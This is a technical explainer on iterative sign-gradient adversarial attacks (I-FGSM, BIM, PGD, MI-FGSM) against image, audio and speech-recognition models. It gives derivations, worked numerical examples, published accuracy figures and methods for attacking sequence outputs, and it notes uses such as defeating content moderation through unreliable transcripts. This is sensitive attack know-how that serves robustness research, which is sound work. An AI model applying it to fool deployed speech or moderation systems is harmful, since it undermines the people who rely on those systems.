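# Iterative sign-gradient attacks (I-FGSM) on audio and sequence-labelling models

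## What does a reader need to know about adversarial examples, sound and sequence outputs?

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) is a way to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output by changing its input very slightly. It moves every number in the input up or down by a small fixed amount, repeats this many times, and keeps the total change within a limit. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio introduced it for image classifiers in 2016. Researchers have since applied it to models that process sound and to models whose output is a sequence, such as speech recognisers. They use it mainly to test robustness. If a model's accuracy collapses under changes a listener would barely notice, the model is less robust than one would expect from its ordinary test score.

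### Adversarial examples and two gradients

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation δ is the signal added to the clean input x, so the adversarial example is x + δ.

A tiny δ can matter because its effects on many input values add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If every input value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, all the small contributions push the output the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output shifts by ε·m·n. This shift grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε, and n is very large for audio. For example, if one second of sound has 16,000 values, ε is 0.001 and every weight has size 0.05,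 changing one value shifts the output by 0.00005, while changing all of them shifts it by 0.8.

Random noise of the same size changes the output far less, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. In this example, choosing each sign at random would typically shift the output by about 0.006. So a model that handles background hiss well may still fail badly under an adversarial perturbation no louder than the hiss.

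Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.25 raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9%. This result supports their argument but doesn't prove it, because a model could fail this test for other reasons.

In a network, no single list of weights gives the right signs, so the attack takes them from a gradient. The loss J(θ, x, y) measures how badly a model with parameters θ matches the right answer y for input x. Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent finds how the loss changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss (Graves, 2012, *Supervised Sequence Labelling with Recurrent Neural Networks*). An attack keeps the weights fixed, finds how the loss changes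 with each *input value*, and changes the input to increase the loss.

A model with one weight and one input shows the difference between training a model and attacking it. Let w = 2 and x = 0.4, so the output w·x is 0.8, and let the right answer be 1. With squared error as the loss, J = 0.04. The gradient with respect to w is −0.16, so training raises w, and at w = 2.1 the loss falls to about 0.026. The gradient with respect to x is −0.8, so an attacker lowers x to increase the loss, which rises to 0.09 at x = 0.35. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, computes both gradients efficiently.

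The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step using only the sign of each entry in the input gradient: δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)). I-FGSM takes many smaller steps of this kind and recomputes the gradient each time.

### Knowledge, aims and limits

A white-box attack uses the model's own parameters and gradients. I-FGSM is a white-box attack because computing ∇ₓJ requires θ. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) also lists the training data among the attacker's needs, but the formula requires only the model, the recording and its label. A developer testing a model in-house has all three.

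An untargeted attack raises the loss on the right answer to get any wrong output. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss on one chosen wrong answer. What counts as a target depends on the task. Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, and *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) defines a targeted attack on them as one that gets a stranger accepted as a specific speaker. In speech recognition, the target may be a whole sentence. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) counted an attack as successful only when the transcript matched their chosen phrase exactly.

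They also thought untargeted attacks on speech recognisers were mostly uninteresting, since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" gains an attacker very little. *TransferBreaker* (2026) argues that these attacks matter because someone who wants to evade content moderation or keyword search needs only an unreliable transcript. The two positions are compatible, since ruining a transcript can hide content that a single misspelling would not. Resistance to untargeted attacks is also a broader measure of robustness. If no allowed perturbation can change the transcript, then none can change it into a particular sentence, but a model that can't be made to output one particular sentence may still output many other wrong ones.

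A norm measures the size of δ, so a limit on the norm defines which changes are allowed. Take δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02). Its max norm, written L∞, is the largest change to any single value, ignoring sign, which is 0.02. Its L2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is √(0.0001 + 0.0004 + 0.0004) = 0.03. The vector (0.03, 0, 0) has the same L2 norm, but its max norm is 0.03. A max-norm limit of 0.02 therefore allows the first vector and rules out the second, even though they are equally long.

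The limit is called the budget, ε, and in I-FGSM it applies to the max norm: each value can change by at most ε, but any number of values can change. If all n values change by the full ε, the L2 norm of the perturbation is ε·√n, so for a fixed ε it grows with the length of the recording.

### Sound as numbers

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and the computer measures that voltage at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. According to *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* (2025), a textbook chapter by Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin, systems often take 16,000 samples a second for microphone speech and 8,000 for telephone speech. A recording can only capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so 16,000 samples a second cover sounds up to 8,000 Hz. Files usually store each sample as a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767. Many programs then divide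 each sample by 32,768, which puts every value between −1 and 1.

How large a given ε is depends on the scale. A budget of 0.004 on the [−1, 1] scale is about 131 steps on the 16-bit integer scale. Carlini and Wagner worked with the integers directly, while *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) attacked images of sound with pixel values from 0 to 255. An ε of 1 would be inaudible on the integer scale and enormous on the [−1, 1] scale. Saving the result as a 16-bit file removes any change smaller than half an integer step.

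Some models take raw samples as input, but many others start with a front end, a fixed computation that turns the waveform into features. The front end first cuts the signal into frames, short overlapping slices that the model treats as single time steps. A common setting is a 25-millisecond frame every 10 milliseconds. At 16,000 samples a second, each frame is 400 samples long and a new one starts every 160 samples, so changing one sample usually changes two or three frames.

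For each frame, the front end computes how much energy the sound has at each frequency. Each frame's values form one column of a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis and frequency along the other. Most speech systems compress the spectrogram with the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does. The formula is m = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz. The range from 0 to 1,000 Hz covers about 1,000 mels, but 7,000 to 8,000 Hz covers only about 138, so the features describe low frequencies in much finer detail. The front end adds up the energy in each of 80 or 128 mel-spaced bands and takes the logarithm of each sum. With 80 bands and about 100 frames a second, one second of audio goes from 16,000 samples to about 8,000 features. Some systems then compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the shape of each frame's spectrum in, typically,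 39 numbers.

Because of the logarithm, doubling the energy in a nearly silent band changes that band's feature by the same amount as doubling it in a loud band. An attack can therefore change the features of a quiet passage considerably with a very quiet perturbation.

### Three kinds of output

Graves sorts sequence tasks by how the labels relate to the input, and the same sorting works well for attacks.

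Some models, such as those for speaker identification, emotion recognition and synthetic speech detection, give one label for a whole clip. They can process the entire recording before labelling it, and the natural measure of error is the percentage of clips they get wrong.

Other models give one label for each time step. A sound event detector marks, frame by frame, where a dog barks or a car passes. Named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text, labels each word in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*, explain the usual scheme, in which B marks the first word of a name, I a word inside it and O everything else. "Marie Curie left New York" becomes B-person, I-person, O, B-location, I-location. A word cannot change by a small amount, so the attack perturbs the numerical vectors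 that represent the words. Each label belongs to a known step, so evaluators can count the wrong ones. Jurafsky and Martin keep the term "sequence labeling" for this case, where output and input have equal length, whereas Graves uses it for all three.

A speech recogniser produces a transcript that isn't aligned to the audio. Its training data pair each recording with its text but don't mark which frames belong to which letter. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, outputs a probability for every character at every frame. A decoding step then merges repeated characters and removes blank symbols. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss used to train such a model, sums over all possible alignments between the frames and the text.

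Because of the decoding step, a model can label a frame wrongly and still produce the correct text. Suppose the six frames of a recording are labelled c c a a t t, which collapses to "cat". Changing the third frame to c makes one frame in six wrong, but the result is still "cat". Changing the fourth frame to o instead also makes one frame in six wrong, but the result is "caot".

Much of the work that describes I-FGSM "on audio" attacks models that assign one label to a whole clip. The papers often call the method by its other name, the basic iterative method (BIM). *FoolHD* (2020) tested it against speaker identification, *A Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks against Speech Emotion Recognition Models* (2024) against emotion recognition, and *Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Synthetic Speech Detection* (2022) against detectors of fake speech. Surveys can share this focus.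 *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) narrowed 4,957 database records to 86 studies and excluded papers that dealt only with speech recognition.

Results from this work may not hold for the other two kinds of output. In a three-second clip with a single label, an attack can use all 48,000 samples to change one decision. When the output is a transcript, the same samples affect many decisions, and a perturbation that ruins one word may leave the next intact. Experiments are needed to show how much this difference matters. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks On Audiovisual Speech Recognition* (2019) describes FGSM as suited to classification models and uses a separate, optimisation-based attack for continuous speech. However, the sign step itself requires only a loss with a gradient, so it is not limited to models that output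 a single label.

### Counting errors and measuring noise

The standard score for a transcript is the word error rate (WER). It is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn the correct transcript into the model's, as a percentage of the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "turn off the light" and the model outputs "turn of light", there is one substitution and one deletion in four words, so the WER is 50%.

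WER can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of extra words. If the speaker says "play music" and the model writes "they may use it now", the two substitutions and three insertions, divided by the two words spoken, give a WER of 250%. An empty transcript scores exactly 100%, since every spoken word counts as a deletion. A WER above 100% therefore means that the model inserted words nobody said.

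The character error rate (CER) is calculated like WER but on characters instead of words, and researchers often prefer it for languages such as Mandarin. Nearly correct words raise it less. Transcribing "test sentence" as "test sentense" gets one of two words wrong, for a WER of 50%, but only one of 13 characters (counting the space), for a CER of 7.7%.

Either figure needs the clean error rate beside it. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, give rough rates for leading systems around 2023–24 of 1.4% on clearly read English audiobooks and 25.5% on dinner-party conversation recorded with distant microphones. A WER of 30% under attack would therefore be far above normal on audiobooks but close to normal on the dinner-party recordings. WER also depends on which text is used as the reference. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*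 (2025), on targeted attacks against software that cleans up noisy speech, computes WER against the *attacker's* chosen speech, so a low figure means that the attack worked. "ASR" usually means automatic speech recognition, but Kamel and colleagues use it for attack success rate.

The usual measure of a perturbation's loudness is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, 20 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂), where x is the clean signal, δ is the perturbation and ‖·‖₂ is the L2 norm. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. If x = (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), with a norm of 0.3, and δ is the earlier (0.01, −0.02, 0.02), with a norm of 0.03, the ratio is 10 and the SNR is 20 dB. *Selective Masking Adversarial Attack on Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2025) writes the formula with squared norms and a factor of 10, which gives the same answer.

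SNR depends on the recording as well as on the perturbation. If the speech's amplitude falls by a factor of ten while δ stays the same, the SNR drops by 20 dB, so the same ε can be negligible in a shout and obvious in a whisper. SNR also doesn't measure what people hear, because it ignores where in time and frequency the perturbation falls.

Carlini and Wagner used a different decibel figure, which compares the highest peak of δ with the highest peak of x and is negative when the perturbation is quieter. Its size can differ from that of the SNR. In the three-number example, the peak figure is −20 dB and the SNR is 20 dB, but if δ is changed to (0.03, 0, 0), the peak figure becomes about −16.5 dB while the SNR stays at 20 dB. Their average of −31 dB for a first version of their attack is therefore not equivalent to an SNR of 31 dB reported elsewhere.

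## How does the iterative method work, and what did it do on images?

I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step, which exactly solves a simplified problem where the loss is linear in the input. This simplification explains why one step often works and why several usually work better.

### Deriving the single step

The attacker is looking for the δ that makes J(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. For a neural network there is no formula for this δ, because the loss bends in complicated ways. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore replaced the loss with its linear approximation near the clean input. If g = ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y) is the gradient there, then

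J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The first term on the right doesn't depend on δ, so only the sum matters. The max norm limits each entry of δ separately, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. The best choice for δᵢ is ε if gᵢ is positive and −ε if gᵢ is negative. Together, these choices give the FGSM perturbation, δ = ε · sign(g). The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

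Suppose g = (0.5, −2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1. The perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise is 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.001 = 0.251. The third value adds almost nothing to the rise but moves as far as the others, because under a max-norm limit, leaving it unchanged would not let the others move further. The sign function in FGSM comes from this choice of norm. Under an L2 limit, leaving the third value unchanged would let the others move further, and maximizing the predicted rise gives δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which moves each value in proportion to its gradient.

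The derivation is exact for logistic regression, a linear model that chooses between two classes. The loss depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, so the best direction is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of clean images and 99% of FGSM images at ε = 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input, so the best direction at x may be a bad one a short distance away.

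### The iterative update

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, start at x₀ = x and recompute the gradient at each step:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y))}.

If an attack step moves any value more than ε from its *clean* value, the Clip function returns it to the nearest edge of the allowed range. The total change to each value therefore stays within ε, however many steps the attack takes. Clip also keeps values within the range the file format can store. For a pixel with a clean value of 250 and ε = 8, the allowed range is 242 to 255, because pixel values cannot exceed 255. Samples in 16-bit audio have similar limits.

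Kurakin and colleagues used a step size of α = 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations, which is 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. A pixel that always moves in the same direction reaches the maximum change, ε, in ε steps, and the extra steps allow for a few reversals. At ε = 16, a pixel can take two of its 20 steps in the wrong direction and still finish at the maximum. They chose this rule by rough judgement, partly to limit computation, since each iteration needs its own gradient. These settings don't carry over to audio, where the values have a different scale.

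They also introduced a targeted version. ImageNet, the photo collection they used, has 1,000 classes, some of them nearly alike, and an untargeted attack may do no more than turn one breed of sled dog into another. The *least-likely-class* method instead aims for the class y_LL that the model considers least probable for the clean image:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{xₙ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y_LL))}.

The plus sign becomes a minus because the attack now lowers the loss on its target. The least likely class is usually very different from the true one, so a successful attack might make the model label a dog as an aeroplane. Replacing y_LL with any other target gives a general targeted attack.

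### A worked example

A loss with two inputs is enough to show what iteration can and can't fix. Let J = x₁ + x₂ − 3x₁x₂, with a clean input of (0, 0) and a budget of ε = 1, so each value must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient is (1 − 3x₂, 1 − 3x₁).

At (0, 0) the gradient is (1, 1), so FGSM moves to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a loss of 2 there, but the true loss is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. This is lower than the starting loss of 0, so the attack has made the model do better on this input. The cause is the curvature from the term −3x₁x₂, which is zero at the start and doesn't affect the gradient there, but outweighs the other terms at (1, 1).

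I-FGSM with α = 0.25 does slightly better. Its first step reaches (0.25, 0.25), where J is 0.31 and the gradient is (0.25, 0.25). Both gradient entries are still positive, so the second step goes to (0.5, 0.5), where J has fallen to 0.25 and the gradient is (−0.5, −0.5). The third step returns to (0.25, 0.25), and the attack then alternates between these two points.

The highest loss within the budget is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). I-FGSM can't reach either point from (0, 0), because the formula is symmetric in x₁ and x₂ and they start out equal, so they always receive the same update. Along the line x₁ = x₂, the highest loss is 1/3, at (1/3, 1/3). A smaller step gets closer to this maximum (with α = 0.1, the loss alternates between 0.33 and 0.32), but the iterates still stay on the line.

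A slightly different starting point changes the outcome completely, as the table shows for a start at (0.1, −0.1).

| Step | From (0, 0) | J | From (0.1, −0.1) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.03 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | (0.35, 0.15) | 0.34 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.6, −0.1) | 0.68 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | (0.85, −0.35) | 1.39 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (1, −0.6) | 2.20 |
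| 5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | (1, −0.85) | 2.70 |
| 6 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 3.00 |

After the first step, x₁ is above 1/3 and x₂ is below it. The gradient's two entries then have opposite signs, and x₁ and x₂ move apart until clipping stops them at the corner.

This is a reason to start from a random point within the budget, but one random start may not be enough. From (0.05, 0.02) the attack gets stuck again, alternating between (0.30, 0.27) and (0.55, 0.52). A random start doesn't make single-step FGSM work here either. A full step from (0.1, −0.1), clipped to the budget, ends at (1, 0.9), where J is −0.8. Because the iterative attack can oscillate, its last point may not be its best, so it makes sense to record the loss at every step and keep the point with the highest loss.

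Real networks are also nonlinear. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) compared single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google researchers. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If every entry in both perturbations had the full size ε, their signs would agree on about 56% of the pixel values, compared with 50% by chance.

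They also tested a random start. On this model, with a budget of 16 on the pixel scale, one gradient step towards the least likely class gave an error rate of 69.6%. Using half the budget for a random step and the other half for a gradient step raised the error rate to 80.0%. Replacing the random step with a second gradient step of the same size raised it further, to 86.3%, but required more computation.

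On other networks the starting point mattered less than it does in the two-variable example. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran an iterative attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attacks ended at points far apart, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Restarts still helped somewhat, because only one attempt has to succeed. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist the attack, accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 iterations from one random start, and 90.4% under 40 iterations from each of 20 random starts.

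### I-FGSM, BIM, PGD and MI-FGSM

Kurakin and colleagues named the attack BIM. Carlini and Wagner (2016) called the same attack "iterative gradient sign" in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Tramèr and colleagues called it I-FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an older and more general optimisation procedure. It takes a gradient step and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest allowed point. "Descent" fits because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues described multi-step FGSM as essentially PGD, and they added the random start and the restarts.

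Under the max norm, projection and clipping are the same operation, since the nearest allowed point is the one where every value that went too far returns to the edge of its range. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes PGD from BIM partly because PGD projects "instead of clipping", but the two operations differ only under other norms. For example, the earlier δ = (0.01, −0.02, 0.02) has an L2 norm of 0.03. Projecting it onto a max-norm budget of 0.015 gives (0.01, −0.015, 0.015), while projecting it onto an L2 budget of 0.015 halves every entry.

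The remaining difference is the random start, which is a setting in software. In CleverHans, an early library of attacks, PGD takes the same main parameters as BIM plus a switch for an initial random perturbation, according to Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) in *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. *Torchattacks* (2020), which describes a similar library, lists the same switch. Results reported as "PGD" with the switch off are therefore I-FGSM results, and *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) uses an I-FGSM-style name for that case.

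Versions of I-FGSM also differ, less visibly, in whether they clip. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) writes I-FGSM without clipping and presents clipping as necessary for PGD. This version stays within the budget only if the steps are small enough, for example α = ε/T for T iterations. With that step size, a value reaches the edge of the budget only if all its steps go in the same direction. If three of ten steps go the wrong way, it ends at 0.4ε. The original rule allows more steps than are needed to reach the edge and clips the excess, so it can use more of the budget. Two papers that both report "I-FGSM, ε = 16, ten steps" may therefore have run attacks of different strength.

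The momentum variant, MI-FGSM, changes the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total of past gradients:

gₙ₊₁ = μ · gₙ + ∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(θ, xₙ, y)‖₁, then xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + α · sign(gₙ₊₁).

The total starts at g₀ = 0. Dividing each new gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of its absolute values, stops iterations with large gradients from dominating. The decay factor μ sets how much past gradients count. With μ = 0 the attack is I-FGSM, and with μ = 1 every past gradient counts equally. Dong and colleagues set α = ε/T and left out clipping, while *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) writes the same attack with clipping.

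| Name | Starting point | Direction of a step | How it stays within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | clean input | sign of the gradient | one step of size ε |
| I-FGSM, BIM, iterative gradient sign | clean input | sign of the current gradient | clipping, or steps that add up to ε |
| PGD with the max norm | usually a random point within the budget | sign of the current gradient | clipping |
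| MI-FGSM | clean input | sign of the accumulated gradients | steps that add up to ε, or clipping |

Dong and colleagues hoped that momentum would carry the attack past poor local maxima. It doesn't help in the two-variable example, because the two values still receive identical updates. With μ = 1 the attack overshoots to (0.75, 0.75), where J is −0.19, before it turns back. On Inception v3 at ε = 16, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the model on all 1,000 test images, so it is impossible to tell from this experiment which was stronger against the model under attack. The adversarial images made on Inception v3 also fooled a second model, Inception v4, 22.8% of the time with I-FGSM and 48.8% with MI-FGSM. FGSM's success rate was 28.2% on Inception v4 and 72.3% on Inception v3 itself.

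### Accuracy on ImageNet in 2016

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM and their two iterative methods on a trained Inception v3 model, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ε from 2 to 128. They plotted top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first choice is right, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the right class is among its first five.

FGSM halved top-1 accuracy even at the smallest budget ε. Accuracy then changed little until ε = 32, and fell slowly to almost zero at ε = 128. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than FGSM for ε below 48 but stopped improving as ε grew. The least-likely-class method made the model misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

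The same three researchers gave exact figures in a companion paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). These are top-1 accuracies for Inception v3 models with ordinary training:

| Attack | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
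| Least-likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The FGSM figures come from a model trained for fewer steps, so a gap of a point or two between the first row and the others means little.

Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that FGSM adds noise of size ε to the whole image, which at high ε makes the picture unrecognisable even to people. That explains why accuracy falls after ε = 32, but not why it stays flat before then. Dong and colleagues offered a reason that fits the flat stretch. FGSM picks its direction at the clean image, using a linear approximation that fails further out. When they raised ε from 1 to 40, FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 eventually fell, while the iterative attacks soon reached 100%. In the two-variable example, the loss along FGSM's direction likewise rises until both values are 1/3 and then drops, so a larger budget only carries the attack further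 past the peak. The two explanations are compatible, since the extra distance is mostly wasted up to about ε = 32 and the noise begins to hide the picture beyond that.

The result for the basic iterative method is harder to explain. At ε = 16 the model still classified 25.9% of all images correctly, about a third of those it got right when clean. Yet Dong and colleagues, using the same kind of model, the same budget and only ten iterations, left none of their 1,000 images correctly classified. Rounding may be part of the reason. Carlini and Wagner showed that when a classifier is almost certain of its answer, the gradient of the usual loss can be so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack would never change the image. The least-likely-class attack would avoid this problem, because its loss has a large gradient when the model is confident in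 another class. But Carlini and Wagner observed the rounding in networks whose training produces extreme confidence, whereas the standard training of Inception v3 includes label smoothing, which discourages it. The discrepancy is a reason to treat the 25.9% as the result of one implementation and not as a limit of the method.

Iteration matters most when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner ran the single-step and iterative attacks on Inception v3 and searched for the smallest ε that worked. For untargeted attacks, both methods succeeded every time, with the same average change of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. For randomly chosen targets, the single-step attack succeeded on 2% of images and the iterative attack on 99%. For the least likely class, the figures were 0% and 98%.

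### Printing and photographing the images

All these tests fed the perturbed values straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether the perturbations would survive in the physical world by printing clean and perturbed images on an office printer and photographing the pages with a phone. QR codes in the corners of each page let a program find and crop the images. The researchers deliberately left lighting, angle and distance loosely controlled and did nothing to make the perturbations more robust.

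They measured the result with a *destruction rate*, which is the percentage of successfully attacked images that the model classifies correctly again after printing and photographing. An image counts as successfully attacked if the model classified it correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack. A high destruction rate means a fragile attack. If an attack fools the model on 50 images and the model gets 20 of them right from the photos, the destruction rate is 40%.

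Each combination of attack and ε used 102 images, chosen in one of two ways. In the average case the choice was random. In the prefiltered case, the researchers picked images that the model classified correctly when clean and wrongly under attack, with at least 80% confidence in the wrong answer. This imitates an attacker who tries many images on a computer and prints only the most convincing ones. The top-1 destruction rates were as follows:

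| Attack | Average, ε = 16 | Prefiltered, ε = 16 | Prefiltered, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 5.1% | 49.5% |
| Basic iterative | 40.4% | 60.0% | 80.8% |
| Least-likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% | 93.1% |

The ranking of the attacks on the photos is the reverse of their ranking in the digital test. At ε = 16 in the average case, the least-likely-class method cut the model's top-1 accuracy to 1.0% on the digital files but only to 60.0% on the photos. FGSM cut it to 36.3% on the files and 36.4% on the photos. With about 100 images, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, much less than the gaps between the three attacks in the prefiltered case at ε = 16.

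Kurakin and colleagues' explanation was that iterative methods find subtler perturbations, which depend on exact combinations of pixel values that printing and photography disturb. The prefiltered results support this. The most confident errors were the sturdiest for FGSM at ε = 16, as one would expect, but they were more fragile than average for the iterative methods, which suggests that the extra confidence came from delicate adjustments.

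A second experiment, with 1,000 images and simulated changes at ε = 16, gave the same order. Adjusting brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods.

However, neither experiment separates the effect of a perturbation's fineness from the effect of its size. FGSM moves essentially every pixel by the full ε, while the iterative methods often leave pixels short of that limit. At the same ε, an FGSM perturbation is therefore usually larger in the L2 norm and might survive better for that reason alone. Comparing perturbations with equal L2 norms would help tell the two explanations apart. The same issue arises in audio when a loudspeaker plays a perturbed recording into a room.

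In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues also found the same order when they tested the images on a different model. They trained two copies of Inception v3 from different random starting weights. Of the adversarial images that the first copy misclassified at ε = 16, the second copy also misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the basic iterative ones and 13% of the least-likely-class ones. They suggested that iterative attacks may overfit to the exact parameters of the model used to compute the gradients.

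## How is one gradient obtained when the output is a sequence?

The I-FGSM update needs the derivative of a single loss with respect to every input value. A sequence model makes many predictions from the same input, so the attacker has to combine them into one loss before taking the sign of its gradient. How the attacker combines them affects which predictions the attack damages. The method also depends on whether the model labels every frame, is trained with CTC, or generates a transcript one token at a time.

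### Adding up the losses of the frames

If every frame has a known label, the simplest choice is to add up the cross-entropy losses of the frames. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right label. For T frames with right labels y₁ to y_T, the total is

J = −log p₁(y₁) − log p₂(y₂) − … − log p_T(y_T).

Some papers divide this by T to get an average. That doesn't change a sign step, because dividing a gradient by a positive number leaves its signs unchanged.

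One input value can affect many terms of the sum, because sequence models carry information between frames. A recurrent network does this with a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates at each frame from the new input and the previous state. This makes its computation a loop, to which the chain rule can't be applied directly. In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) unrolled the network into a chain with one copy per frame, so that backpropagation works as usual. Training uses the same method, called backpropagation through time.

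In a network with one input per frame and the state hₜ = 0.5·hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, raising x₁ by 1 raises h₁ by 1, h₂ by 0.5 and h₃ by 0.25. If the losses of the three frames have derivatives of −0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 with respect to their own states, the derivative of the total loss with respect to x₁ is −0.2 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.2. The attack therefore raises x₁, which lowers the loss on frame 1 but raises the combined loss on frames 2 and 3 by more.

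Papernot and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could change chosen steps of an output sequence. They trained a small recurrent network on 100 synthetic pairs of sequences, each ten steps long, in which each output step depended strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. They computed the derivative of every output step with respect to every input step, and changed only inputs that had a large effect on the chosen outputs and a small effect on the others. To alter output steps 5 and 8, they made large changes at input steps 4 and 6, which fits the delays built into the data. This is one example on a toy problem, with no reported success rate, and it used the derivatives to choose which inputs to change instead of changing all of them, as FGSM does. They also note that FGSM works on a recurrent network whenever the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. The same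 is true of I-FGSM, which repeats the FGSM step.

### Frames the model already gets wrong

When an attacker raises the summed loss, the frames that the model already gets wrong can dominate the gradient. A network's last layer gives each label a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the right label has probability p, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to its logit is p − 1, which has size 1 − p. A frame with p = 0.99 therefore contributes only 0.01 to the gradient, while a frame with p = 0.01 contributes 0.99, or 99 times as much. The model already gets the second frame wrong, so pushing it further gains the attacker nothing. If 98 frames with p = 0.99 push the gradient for an input value one way, and one frame with p = 0.01 pushes it the other way with equal strength apart from these weights, the single frame determines the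 sign, because 0.99 is greater than 98 × 0.01 = 0.98.

This problem matters when the attacker is trying to make as many labels as possible wrong. It doesn't arise for a model that gives one label to a whole clip, because the attack has succeeded once that label is wrong, and any further rise in the loss is harmless.

Most work on this problem comes from semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel of an image. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) splits the loss into one part for correctly labelled pixels and another for wrongly labelled ones. In step t of T, the wrongly labelled pixels get a weight of λ = (t − 1)/(2T) and the correctly labelled ones a weight of 1 − λ. The wrongly labelled pixels therefore have no weight in the first step and almost the same weight as the others in the last. The rest of the attack is ordinary PGD with sign steps.

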